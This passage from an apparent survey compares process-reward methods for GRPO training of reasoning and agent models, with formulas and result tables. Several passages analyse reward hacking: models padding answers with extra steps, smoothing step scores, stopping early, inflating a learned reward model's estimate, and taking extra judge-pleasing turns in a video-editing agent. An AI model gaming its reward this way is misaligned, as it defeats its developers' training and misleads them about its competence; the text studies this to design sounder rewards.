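A right answer earns 1, or 0.5 if any drop reaches 0.3. A wrong answer earns 0. GRPO then uses this number as an ordinary outcome reward.

Stopping early no longer helps, because an unfinished answer is wrong, and padding the end doesn't help either. If answer A (0.9, 0.6, 0.6) is right, its reward is 0.5 because its score falls by a third after the first step. Adding three steps scored 0.9 at the end leaves the reward at 0.5. But inserting one step scored 0.75 between the first and second raises the reward to 1, because it splits the fall into drops of 17% and 20%. A model could learn to smooth its scores this way, but it can gain only once per answer.

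The size of the penalty matters only in groups with both right and wrong answers. If all answers are right, normalization cancels it, so one penalized answer among eight gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.05. The model averaged 58.2% on six benchmarks with a penalty of 0.5 and 56.3% with a penalty of 1, which treats a suspicious right answer as wrong. With the 0.5 penalty, PS-GRPO raised the average by 6.8% relative to the untrained model, compared with 3.1% for ordinary GRPO.

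### A fixed scale with an outcome shift

*PRPO* keeps the full step scores and shifts them by the outcome. A token in segment $j$ of answer $i$ gets

$$A_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij}-0.5}{0.289} + R_i - \text{mean}(R),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, before a penalty for long answers. In a group that is half right, a segment scored 0.9 gets +2.38 in a right answer and +0.38 in a wrong one. So the outcome shifts the advantage without always deciding its sign. If every answer is wrong, the shift disappears and the same segment gets +1.38.

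The cap of six segments per answer and the length penalty both limit padding, regardless of the formula. Once an answer passes 1,024 tokens, the penalty subtracts about 1, which is half the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the outcome shift would limit padding by itself.

Accuracy depends heavily on where the boundaries between steps fall. With the usual splits at uncertain tokens, a 1.5B model reached 64.4% on MATH. It reached only 29.8% with segments of equal length and 2.4% with random boundaries, even though all three runs included the outcome term. The paper suggests that a segment cut in the wrong place mixes sound and faulty reasoning, so any score for it rewards or punishes part of the text unfairly.

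### Scoring the chance of a first mistake

Conditional Reward Modeling, the method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, builds the outcome into the step score itself. Its reward model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ puts the solution beyond recovery, given that no earlier step has. The reward for the step is

$$r_t = \log(1-h_t),$$

which is never positive. By the chain rule of probability, the rewards add up to

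$$\sum_t r_t = \log\prod_t (1-h_t),$$

the logarithm of the estimated probability that the answer is right. An extra step can only leave this total unchanged or lower it. If $1-h_t$ takes the values of the step scores used so far, A totals −1.13, and A′, with its three padding steps, totals −1.44.

The training setup preserves this property because, like PURE, it subtracts a baseline once per token, regardless of how many steps remain. Pooled centering would remove it. In a group of A, B and A′, the mean reward is −0.42, so subtracting the mean changes a padding step's reward from −0.11 to +0.32. The centered totals are then +0.14 for A, −1.24 for B and +1.10 for A′.

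The paper compares this reward with a standard PRM and with PQM, a scorer trained to rank steps against one another, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each without a checker. Under the standard PRM and PQM, accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed as answers became excessively long and the repetition score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on recurring word sequences, approached 1. With conditional rewards, training avoided this collapse and accuracy improved. The sign of the reward may explain much of the difference.

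The step rewards are also tied less closely to the outcome than the derivation implies. The paper cites the theory of potential-based shaping, which guarantees that rewards for progress do not change which behavior is best under the original reward. Without a checker, the original reward is zero everywhere. Training then maximizes the reward model's estimate of success, which the model being trained might inflate like any other learned score. The obvious risk is stopping early. Answer D, which consists of only A's first step, totals −0.11 unless the reward model scores it as unfinished.

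Yet the results without a checker were good, averaging 48.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for training on checked answers alone and 49.7% for both together. Such figures are noisy, however. On AIME 2024, for example, the model solved 13 of 30 problems without the checker and 10 with it.

### Fading the step reward out

A program can also apply each step reward only to its own turn. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, the October 2026 study of video editing, trained a 9B model on four kinds of task involved in making movie trailers. The program normalized the judge's per-turn scores separately from the outcome. It compared each turn only with turns at the same index in other attempts, multiplied the result by 0.5, and did not add in results from later turns.

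Keeping that weight fixed for all 50 updates raised the process reward but hurt the outcome. A second version kept the weight until update 20, lowered it to zero by update 30, and trained on outcomes alone after that.

| | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Weight faded to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (0 to 1) | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score on the longest tasks | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
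| Turns per attempt | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts cut off by a budget | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

The fixed weight nearly doubled the number of turns, although the formula neither sums step rewards nor uses a pooled mean. Because turns are compared at the same index, an extra turn with an average score earns no advantage, but a model can still gain by choosing extra turns that the judge scores above average. For example, if one attempt inspects another clip at turn 30 while another delivers its finished edit, and the judge prefers the inspection, training favors inspecting. The outcome term should penalize attempts that never finish, but it gives no signal when every attempt in the group runs out of budget.

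Fading the step-reward weight kept some of what the model had learned early on. It still looked at far more frames than the model trained on outcomes alone. Nearly all of its overall lead came from the longest tasks, where it added sound and transitions to a rough cut. It also kept some of the bad habit, making almost twice as many tool calls. The researchers chose the interval for fading the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so another project would need its own trial run or a rule for detecting when the two rewards diverge.

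### What step rewards add to a reliable check

If these methods need a reliable answer check anyway, step rewards must improve on training with outcome rewards alone to be worth adding. All the papers report that they do.

| Method | Model and test | Outcome only | With process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO (Tan and colleagues) | 7B, OlympiadBench | 46.3% | 51.3% |
| *VeriGate* | 1.5B, mean of six | 24.8% | 27.8% |
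| *PRPO* | 1.5B, MATH | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Centering among wrong answers | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| Conditional rewards and checker | 7B, mean of six | 43.7% | 49.7% |
| Video editing, faded weight | 9B, overall score | 0.413 | 0.447 |

Gains of three to six points on the mathematics tests are worthwhile, but each comes from the paper that proposed the method. Running the PRM also lengthened one training step of *PRPO* from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds, and ordinary GRPO could have used the extra time to sample more answers. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* partly addresses this objection, since its model sampled eight answers per question while the outcome-only model in the table sampled sixteen. PAPO gives its judge a full reference solution, which is more information than a checker uses.

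The case for step rewards is strongest when the checker gives every answer in a group the same score, because outcome rewards then provide no training signal. As the 7B model in Tan and colleagues' experiments improved, the share of sampled answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% under outcome rewards, and accuracy fell from its peak of 46.3% to 43.0%. With PAPO, the share stayed near 44% and accuracy kept rising. Any scores that varied within those groups would have provided a signal, but random scores left the model at 37% to 39% accuracy, so the judge's scores for the reasoning did carry information.

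Other results are less encouraging. Gao and colleagues' clipped and differenced scores changed accuracy by less than a point when the model always chose its most likely token. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, a PRM that served only as a baseline did no better than outcome rewards. A team could reasonably leave out step rewards for mathematics with an exact checker and problems of suitable difficulty.

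The objection is weaker when the final result can't be checked exactly. In the video study, the longest tasks gained the most from step rewards, and their outcome score came entirely from a language model judging the finished edit.
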